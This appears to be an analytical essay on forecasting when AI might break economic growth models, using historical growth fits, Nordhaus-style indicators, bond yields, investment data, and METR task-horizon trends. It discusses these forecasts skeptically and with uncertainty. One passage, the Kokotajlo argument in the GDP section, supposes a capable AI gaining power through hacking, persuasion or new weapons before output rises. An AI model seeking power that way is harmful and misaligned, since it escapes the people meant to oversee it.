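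To estimate when this might happen, Hanson assumed that output doubles about the same number of times in each mode before the next one begins. It had doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. On that basis, the mode after industry should have started in 1976 or 1996, but both dates had passed by the time he revised the paper. A version with four modes gave 1963, 2032 and 2066, and 2162 if he included the earlier growth of animal brains as a mode. He concluded only that a transition might come within the next century.

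The current growth mode has so far been slower than in Hanson's fit of the three-mode model. Industry and farming contribute equally in 2020 in that fit, which implies that world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year around then. In Roodman's series, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew by about 3.7% a year. Hanson calculated the speed of the next mode from his fit of the current one.

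His model still fitted past output far better, with an average error of 1.7% against 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But his model also had more adjustable parameters, and the patterns it projects forward come from two or three transitions.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman wanted to know how much chance could have changed the path of history, and therefore how wide the range of dates should be. He modelled world output with an equation that can be written informally as:

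growth of output = s × output^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the feedback from output to growth, and s measures how strongly reinvested output raises future output. δ is usually negative and represents depreciation. The random shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. If B is zero, growth doesn't depend on the size of the economy, but if B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster and its output can reach infinity.

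Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling output makes the feedback term about 46% larger. His preferred data start in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and end in 2019, with world output of $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars.

He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. Among twenty that started in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still hadn't by the year 5000. Histories that start from the output of 2019 vary much less, with a median date for infinite output of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. Growth becomes explosive slightly earlier. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives 2043 as the date by which the model puts a 50% chance on growth of at least 30% a year.

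The date changes by more than that range when Roodman uses other data.

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 2047 |
| Preferred data, with early output lower | 2050 |
| Preferred data, with early output higher | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output estimates, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
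| Output since 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

The most worrying result is for data ending in 2000, which gives a singularity in 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved the date to 2047, so the singularity was still about three decades away.

Slow growth since 2019 has probably pushed the projected date back again. Roodman describes a smooth curve on which output reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Extended backwards, the curve passes through about $79 trillion in 2019 and $133 trillion in 2026, growing 7.6% a year. The world economy has been growing at only about 3%. World output is now below Roodman's curve in both level and growth rate, whereas population in the 1980s was growing too slowly for von Foerster's formula but was still above it in total.

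Roodman himself found signs that his model fit the data poorly. He repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and checked where actual output fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. All four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the results should have been scattered evenly, without these runs of high and low values. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century had departed from the earlier pattern.

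In the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but this assumes the equation has the right form. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He thinks the result may mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that the instability could push output up or down. In one simulation where production used up natural resources, output began to explode as before, then fell to zero when the resources ran out.

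### How much the early data can support

Nobody measured world output in the ancient world or the Middle Ages. Roodman took estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, assumed subsistence income in 10,000 BCE, and filled the gaps by letting income per person rise and fall with population. This makes average income drop slightly between 1300 and 1400, after the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe became better off.

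The population figures are also very uncertain. Roodman used error margins of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates mostly agree, but largely because their authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers. For still earlier dates, a single mistake can matter a great deal, because Hanson's data include only two estimates from before 10,000 BCE. One of them, half a million people, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, but Roodman got 9.65 million when he multiplied the area and population density given in that paper.

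Roodman's date moved by only three or four years when he lowered the earliest output figures by up to 63% or multiplied them by up to 2.7. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it can't show whether growth accelerated gradually between the known points or jumped.

The preferred series also has only 36 observations. Continents had little contact with one another before 1500, so studying them separately could have provided independent tests. But Roodman found that the records for the Americas and Africa were too thin for this, and that Eurasia made up so much of the world total that studying it alone changed little.

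Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data don't establish a continuous acceleration. When he fitted an equation similar to Roodman's to population up to 1700, the exponent corresponding to B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. Zero would mean ordinary exponential growth, and 0.5 is close to what Roodman found for population, so the data before industrialisation can't distinguish the two. Garfinkel added that these data were also too unreliable for his own test to be strong evidence.

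He thinks it at least as plausible that growth rose because one kind of economy replaced another. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, had little organised research, and left most people poor and uneducated. Industrial societies changed all of this within a few centuries. Even the rapid population growth between 1500 and 1800 might be due in large part to a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

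A commenter on Garfinkel's essay replied that growth must have sped up well before industrialisation. If output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone thinks it grew. But the commenter also calculated that if output had only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, steady growth would imply a hundredfold rise over the earlier 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe. The case for early acceleration therefore depends heavily on the estimate of output in the year 1, which could be wrong by 75%.

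If industrialisation was a single break, there is no curve to extrapolate to 2047. Another break could still happen, but one or two earlier examples provide almost no evidence about when. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth might accelerate in episodes. He argued that this doesn't make a further acceleration less likely, since Hanson also modelled episodes and still expected a huge change within a century. That seems right about the possibility of an acceleration, but it doesn't support the 2047 date.

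Open Philanthropy's report takes a similar position. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so by simple extrapolation it would reach 30% within decades. The report gives more weight to steady growth for the near future, because the recent data are better, and more weight to acceleration over longer periods.

### Replacing people in the feedback loop

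Open Philanthropy argues that AI could restore Kremer's feedback loop despite the fall in fertility, because AI could replace people as the source of ideas and higher output would pay for more AI systems to do research. Parents chose to have fewer children as they got richer, but companies might keep buying more AI as long as it was profitable.

This argument assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all of the work, since any essential tasks left to people could become bottlenecks.

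It also assumes that someone keeps reinvesting the extra output. In Kremer's model, this happened without anyone planning it, because better-fed families had more surviving children. But owners or governments have to choose to build data centres, and they might prefer to spend the money on something else. Roodman lists this as a weakness of his own model, which doesn't let people change how much they invest as their circumstances change.

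Finally, research has to remain productive enough as ideas get harder to find. Using US data from 1930 to 2015, Roodman estimates that every 1% improvement in technology makes a dollar of research about 3% less productive. In his illustrative model, where higher output feeds back into every input except natural resources, that decline would have to exceed about 9% before output could settle at a constant level. Diminishing returns on the scale seen so far would therefore not stop growth from accelerating if AI restored that feedback.

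Even if all of this is right, it doesn't justify the 2047 date. Roodman's curve reflects how quickly extra output turned into extra people and ideas over 12,000 years. It takes about two decades to raise a worker, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the hardware. A feedback loop that runs on AI would move at a different speed, and it could start only once AI was able to do the work. Historical data on population and output can't show when that will be.

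## What current economic data and markets show

If AI began to drive growth, the change should appear in economic statistics, and perhaps earlier in financial markets, because prices there depend on what investors expect. William Nordhaus devised the best-known test for this change. He used his growth model to work out how an accelerating economy would differ from one growing steadily, then checked US data for each difference.

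### Nordhaus's tests

In the 2017 revision of his paper, Nordhaus ran one test on what people buy and six on how firms produce it.

The consumption test is whether people spend a growing share of their money on whatever gets cheaper fastest. If they do, fast-improving industries gradually come to dominate the economy and raise its growth rate. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across 89 categories of US consumption, using data from 1929 onward. People spent a slightly smaller share on the categories whose prices fell fastest, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telecommunications, internet services and similar products were exceptions, taking a rising share of spending even as they became cheaper. But in his model, even a strong shift in demand can't produce a singularity by itself, so the production tests matter more.

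The most important of these tests is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Nordhaus couldn't reliably distinguish it from 1, so the test provides almost no evidence either way.

Productivity growth was clearer evidence against an approaching singularity. It should rise as a singularity approaches, but in the United States it peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus added that even a rise would have been weak evidence of one, because many things besides AI can raise productivity.

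Capital's share of income did rise, as the model predicts, by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000. At the recent pace, it would reach 80%, the level that goes with 20% growth in his simulation, around 2100, give or take 20 years. He suspected that the recent pace overstated the trend, since part of the rise may come from housing or measurement errors.

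The stock of capital should also grow faster and faster relative to output, but the ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960. Information capital had become a larger share of total capital, although the share of computers and related equipment had recently shrunk. At the average pace since 1960, information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

Nordhaus's last test was for productivity growth that the official figures miss. If computers were improving much faster than statisticians recorded, the industries that use them should show large productivity gains with no other explanation. He found no broad gains of this kind up to 2014.

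The futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks official figures miss most of the benefit of digital products because so many of them are free. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) quotes his estimate that social media gave Americans more than $1 trillion of value a year around 2019, or about 5% of US GDP. If all of it had appeared over fifteen years, counting it would have raised measured annual growth by about a third of a percentage point. An error of that size matters for measuring living standards, but it couldn't hide growth of 20% a year.

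Nordhaus's 2017 revision dropped two tests from an earlier set, which the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises. One was whether capital goods were getting cheaper quickly, and outside computing they weren't. The other was whether wage growth was accelerating, as it does in his simulation, but it was slowing. He replaced these with tests of substitution and mismeasurement, which he kept in the version published in 2021. Each set produced two positive results, both pointing to a date about a century away.

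In the Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson wrote that Nordhaus's paper set a good standard for later work, but that its model was "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity". For example, the tests provide little evidence about a singularity that begins with automated research. A commenter in the forum discussion complained that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model of technology, but still counted the results as evidence against a singularity soon.

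The projected dates are the weakest part of the exercise because they assume that capital's share will keep rising at its recent pace, and AI could change that pace. If AI made the share rise ten times as fast, it would go from 40% to 80% in under nine years.

How much warning the data would give also depends on the model. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share rises for decades before growth reaches 20%, which would give economists plenty of warning. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the economy can go from fully automated software research to a singularity within six years, which leaves little time for a new trend to stand out from ordinary variation. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence that an acceleration hadn't begun by 2014, but they don't help much in predicting when one might begin.

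### The same tests on newer data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats Nordhaus's exercise every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses twelve indicators, including three of his tests. The table compares his results with the lab's ratings of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result (2017) | Stanford's rating (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines easily replace workers | Ambiguous | Dropped |
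| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped |
| Information capital's share rises | Yes, but more than a century away | Mild evidence in two series, strong in one |
| Official figures miss productivity growth | No | Dropped |

The lab dropped the substitution and mismeasurement tests because it couldn't get timely data. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because, in theory, the ratio could rise or fall. Companies might build a lot of capital before it produced much, which would raise the ratio, but the ratio would fall later as each machine kept producing more.

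One of the new indicators measures how close the economy is to machines that build machines. For each dollar that people spend on electronics, the lab traces through the whole supply chain how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If capital received all of it, factories could in principle reproduce themselves without labour. Capital's share is flat or slightly falling. Growth in total output and in energy use is close to its historical average, while electricity generation shows a slight uptick.

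In total, the lab rates six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation".

An indicator can earn a strong rating just by continuing a rise that began before 2010. The lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulates how the indicator would have varied if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. The lab designed the test this way because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. Its two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab describes both as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither shows that AI has changed anything.

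Chance also produces some positive ratings. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20% chance of being rated mild or strong evidence, so on average two or three of the twelve would get one of those ratings. A small movement can change a rating too. For example, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in June and mild evidence in July, without changing its description of them.

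Recent productivity figures look better than the lab's neutral rating suggests. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He thought the benefits of earlier investment in AI were starting to appear, but wanted to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. Growth of 2.7% in one year is within the range of past booms.

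The labour market may provide earlier signs, because employers could stop hiring for some jobs long before total output changed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks payrolls at 25,000 US firms. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the gap is much smaller, with employment growing by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

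Researchers disagree about why hiring of young people is weak. The lab cites one study that attributes it to remote work, and others that find no effect of AI on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, so even a large change in their prospects barely affects the totals that economists forecast.

### How late output figures would be

Gross domestic product (GDP) may be slow to reveal explosive growth, even though such growth is defined by output. The economist Diane Coyle, writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), calls GDP growth a lagging indicator at best and thinks conventional statistics still struggle to capture even the older digital economy.

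FAI's article includes a simple test of how quickly US growth figures could reveal a break. It fits a standard statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and calculates the range that should contain 99% of results up to the end of 2027. Annualized growth of 10% in a quarter would fall well outside that range, but 5% would fall inside it, so growth could more than double for a quarter without giving good evidence of a break.

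Even 10% growth in a quarter could have another cause, such as recovery from a recession or an epidemic. The statistical office publishes its first estimate about a month after each quarter ends and revises it later. GDP data could therefore confirm explosive growth within months of its start, but would give no warning of it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, argues more broadly against relying on output, because he thinks people could lose the ability to prevent a disaster before growth accelerates. A capable AI system might gain power through hacking, persuasion or new weapons before generating much revenue. A company might also keep its best systems for its own research, where they would add little to measured output while improving the next ones.

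This matters more for deciding when to worry about AI than for dating the failure of economic models. A model that forecasts output hasn't failed while output still behaves normally, whatever is happening in AI labs. But if the cause comes before the change in output, economists who watch only output will learn about the threshold after it has been crossed, so they also need evidence of what companies and investors expect.

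### What companies' spending implies

Companies build data centres years before they can earn the money back, so their spending shows what they expect from AI. That spending is already large enough to affect growth. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who removed data centres and information processing technology from US growth in early 2025 and found almost no growth left. This doesn't show that AI was making the economy more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Without the boom, some of the workers and money would have gone into other projects.

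In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer future growth from the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They collected the figures mostly from company filings.

| Year | Spending ($ billions) | Relative to US GDP | Relative to US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
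| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The percentages are approximate because the companies also spend outside the United States. For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies expect to at least break even. In their model, the most profitable amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so a company that expects each machine to produce more will buy more machines. This lets them calculate the productivity that would justify a given investment. The spending planned up to 2027 is justified if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its previous level.

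That boom alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect is far smaller. Based on the tasks AI can do, he estimates that it will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for a further boom of the same size in each of two years, with a 50% chance each time, which gives a 25% chance of none, 50% of one and 25% of two. In the highest scenario, which they call the singularity, the extra growth by 2030 is 58 points according to their abstract and about 40 according to their introduction. Over four years, that would add roughly 9% to 12% a year to ordinary growth. Most official forecasts would then be badly wrong, but growth would still be well below the explosive rate of 30%.

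The estimated chance of another boom is 4% in each year after 2030, based on stock market valuations. In the lowest scenario, the extra growth by 2050 is 30% on average, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 58%. In the highest scenario, it is 200% on average, with a one-in-ten chance of more than about 400%.

These numbers depend on the companies being right about demand. If they have overestimated it, as telecommunications companies did in the 1990s, the same spending would imply losses instead of growth. The 2027 total is also uncertain, since no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chance of further booms rather than estimating it from the spending. They chose 50% as the most uncertain value possible and checked that it produced a range consistent with industry forecasts. The investment data are therefore evidence of expectations for the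 next few years, but much weaker evidence about whether growth will keep accelerating afterwards.

### How expected growth affects interest rates

Bond prices can reflect expectations further into the future, because some governments borrow for 30 years or more. The argument for using them is based on the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after inflation.

Suppose households expect to consume 30% more next year. An extra dollar will then be worth less to them than an extra dollar today, so they will want to borrow against their future income. Everyone can't borrow at once, so the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. In the standard model, it settles where:

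1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. The exponent θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone whose consumption rises 30% values an extra dollar about 77% as much as before.

With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the real interest rate is about 3% if everyone expects growth of 2% a year, and about 31% if everyone expects 30%. With θ at 2, the rates are about 5% and 71%. Under either assumption, real interest rates would be far higher than today's if bond investors expected explosive growth.

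The risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. A 1% chance of extinction each year, which amounts to a 26% chance over 30 years, adds about one percentage point to the rate.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using this relationship to forecast transformative AI. They tested it on data from many countries, using surveys of expected inflation to calculate real interest rates, and found that long-term rates were higher where people expected faster growth.

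In the post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. AI that accelerated growth and AI that threatened extinction would both raise rates, so low rates seemed to count against both.

### How much a bond yield can reveal

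Interest rates are a much weaker signal when investors think explosive growth is possible but unlikely. The table shows the real yield on a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years, using the same formula with ρ at 1% and θ at 1. Growth is either 2% throughout, or 2% at first and 30% from the date shown.

| Chance of explosive growth | Yield if it would start after 20 years | Yield if it would start after 10 years |
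|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 11.7% | 21.1% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the bond's yield by less than half a percentage point. If growth explodes, people will be so rich that the payment hardly matters to them, so the bond's price depends mostly on what happens if growth stays normal.

Real yields often move by half a point for other reasons, such as government borrowing or central bank policy. A low yield is therefore strong evidence that investors don't see explosive growth as almost certain, but only weak evidence that they have ruled it out.

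The yield is also a poor guide to when explosive growth would start. If such growth has a 10% chance of happening, moving its start forward by ten years changes the yield by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Investors could learn more by comparing bonds of different maturities, since the yield on a ten-year bond should hardly change in response to growth that starts after the bond has been repaid. Stanford's tracker uses ten-year bonds, so its interest-rate indicator covers only the period to about 2036.

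Wachter and Wachter find a similarly weak response in their model. Expected long-run growth reaches about 7% a year, but the interest rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point, because that growth depends on booms that may never come. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises more, by about three percentage points.

### When growth might lower interest rates

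The formula treats the whole population as one household, a serious simplification when AI could make some people rich and leave others without wages. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which households differ. In its main version, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly for bonds of every maturity, even if AI spreads quickly.

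A simple case shows how inequality could do this. Suppose a worker expects AI to cut her consumption by 10% next year, while the owners of AI companies get much richer. With the same values of ρ and θ, she would lend money even at a real interest rate of −9%, because she will need the money more next year than now. If people like her hold most bonds, and the owners of AI companies can't or won't borrow enough from them, interest rates can fall while the economy booms.

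Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring more of the goods people already have, or goods that nobody could buy before. Someone who owns a good television gains little from a second. But if a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to life goes on sale in 2040, a dollar saved until then could be worth more than a dollar spent now. People who expected such products would save more, and interest rates would fall.

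These objections weaken the inference from low interest rates that transformative AI is far off, but they don't reverse it. Growth of 30% a year would still raise rates enormously if it reached most households as familiar goods. Low rates are therefore stronger evidence against a confident expectation of that kind of growth than against transformative AI in general.

### How markets have reacted to AI progress

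Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, studied how US bond yields changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If investors saw each release as a step towards explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds.

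In a simple version of the standard model, this fall means that investors became less optimistic about growth, or less likely to expect an extreme outcome, good or bad. In a model like Maresca's, it could mean that they took transformative AI more seriously, so the direction of the movement isn't enough to show which interpretation is right.

This kind of study also measures only how markets react to surprises. If investors had expected an even better model, an impressive release would be disappointing news. There were few major releases in those two years, and other news affected bond prices in the weeks that followed. The results show that bond markets may respond to AI progress, but they can't be used to predict when AI would break ordinary economic models.

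### Whether markets could price a new regime

All of these methods assume that investors have thought about the possibility of explosive growth and acted on their conclusions. They have a large incentive to do so. In the example where growth explodes after 20 years, the price of the 30-year bond would fall by 46% if investors went from ignoring the possibility to giving it a 50% chance. Anyone who had bet against the bond beforehand would make a large profit without waiting for AI to arrive.

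But the bet pays off early only if other investors change their minds. A fund manager who expected explosive growth in 2046 might first have to explain years of losses to clients. Nobody would collect if AI caused extinction, and if growth exploded, the winnings would arrive when money mattered least. Investors can still price ordinary risks despite these problems, because they can learn from earlier recessions, defaults and wars. But no investor has seen an economy grow by 30% a year, so nobody can check whether bond investors would anticipate it.

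## What trends in AI capability imply

Tests of AI systems might give earlier warning than output or bond prices, because they show what the systems can do before companies use them much. To turn test results into a date for the automation of AI research, a forecaster chooses a measure of capability, decides what score would mean that AI can do this research without people, and extends the past trend to that score. This automation could come years before economic models fail.

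### From 16 hours to a working month

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its task horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task is. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

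*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours).

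Suppose AI could take over AI research once its horizon reached a working month, or 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at each doubling time and across METR's interval.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 131 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 13 months | 19 months | 30 months |
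| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months |

Anthropic published the model's technical report in April 2026. Counting from then, the dates run from September 2026, which has already passed, to October 2028.

Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to automate research, and the choice of target affects the forecast about as much as the doubling time does. If the target is a working year (2,000 hours), a model starting at 16 hours needs seven doublings, which take 20 months at the fastest rate and four years at the slowest.

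The 50% success rate is also questionable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar and points out that models have much more room to improve at 80% or 95%. If the horizon were a fifth as long at the reliability a company needs, it would reach a working month about seven months later at the fastest rate and 16 months later at the slowest.

Under exponential growth, misjudging the starting level by a factor of two moves the forecast date by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the target is.

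### Where the measurements stop

METR warns that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. To find a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has few that are hard enough. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. Once a model can solve some of the hardest tasks, the results no longer put a firm upper limit on what it can do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

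Errors in the recorded times that humans take to complete tasks also distort the result. METR (2026) found that correcting them might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would shorten a 16-hour horizon to about 11 hours and delay the date when horizons reach one working month by about half a doubling time.

The working-month target is ten times as long as the longest tasks METR's tests can reliably measure, so the current tests couldn't show that a model can do month-long tasks even if one already could. Longer tests would be expensive. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a month-long task would cost about $25,000, and METR needs several successful attempts at many tasks.

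An AI with a reliable horizon of a month might still be unable to do research. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. Models also consistently fail at some tasks within their horizon. GPT-5's horizon was between 90 minutes and three hours, but of the tasks that take people that long, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A model with a month-long horizon might likewise be unable to do certain kinds of research, and these could become bottlenecks.

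METR has tried a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and that the models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The highest equals about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the results come from only one contest, but that contest tests the kind of open-ended optimisation that AI research involves.

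### Whether progress is accelerating

The estimates of an 89-day and a seven-month doubling time differ partly because of a disagreement about what changed around 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and for other models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several other curves fitted almost as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

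*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. If reasoning models caused this acceleration, it might not last. The post forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, uses a sizable share of companies' computing power. After that, companies can't expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power.

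A METR investigation inside Anthropic found evidence to the contrary. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026, including results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own index of test scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace doubled, it would therefore have risen by only about 20% without that help.

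Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.

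### The case for an intelligence explosion

Twenty-two researchers argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) that AI might soon dramatically speed up its own development. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*).

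Chan and colleagues say that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They base this on METR's horizon and a doubling time of about three months. That doubling time implies an earlier date. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubled every three months, it would reach three working months by the middle of 2027 and about four working years by mid-2028. To reach three to six working months in mid-2028, it would need to double about every five months.

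Once AI matched expert researchers, it could do the work of millions of them. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and in one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

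That many researchers would keep progress accelerating only if the returns parameter r were above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1.

They average the estimates and calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. A year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. (Li and colleagues' version reaches infinity slightly sooner than this, because Chan and colleagues let the pace rise only once per doubling.)

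The time needed to reach a tenfold pace depends heavily on which estimate of r is used. If β stays at 1.01, the pace in the continuous equation reaches tenfold after about two and a half years with an r of 1.2, after about six months with an r of 1.9, and never with an r below 1.

The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have needed more chips, which would make r too high. They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. They are based on the number of people publishing papers as a measure of research effort, and the result depends on which papers count as part of the field.

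Chan and colleagues describe several other obstacles:

- Companies use a lot of computing power to test ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether they do.
- The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but fields such as biology may need slower experiments.
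- Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and there is no data on which ones or how much they would slow progress.
- A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how quickly each generation of AI can build the next.

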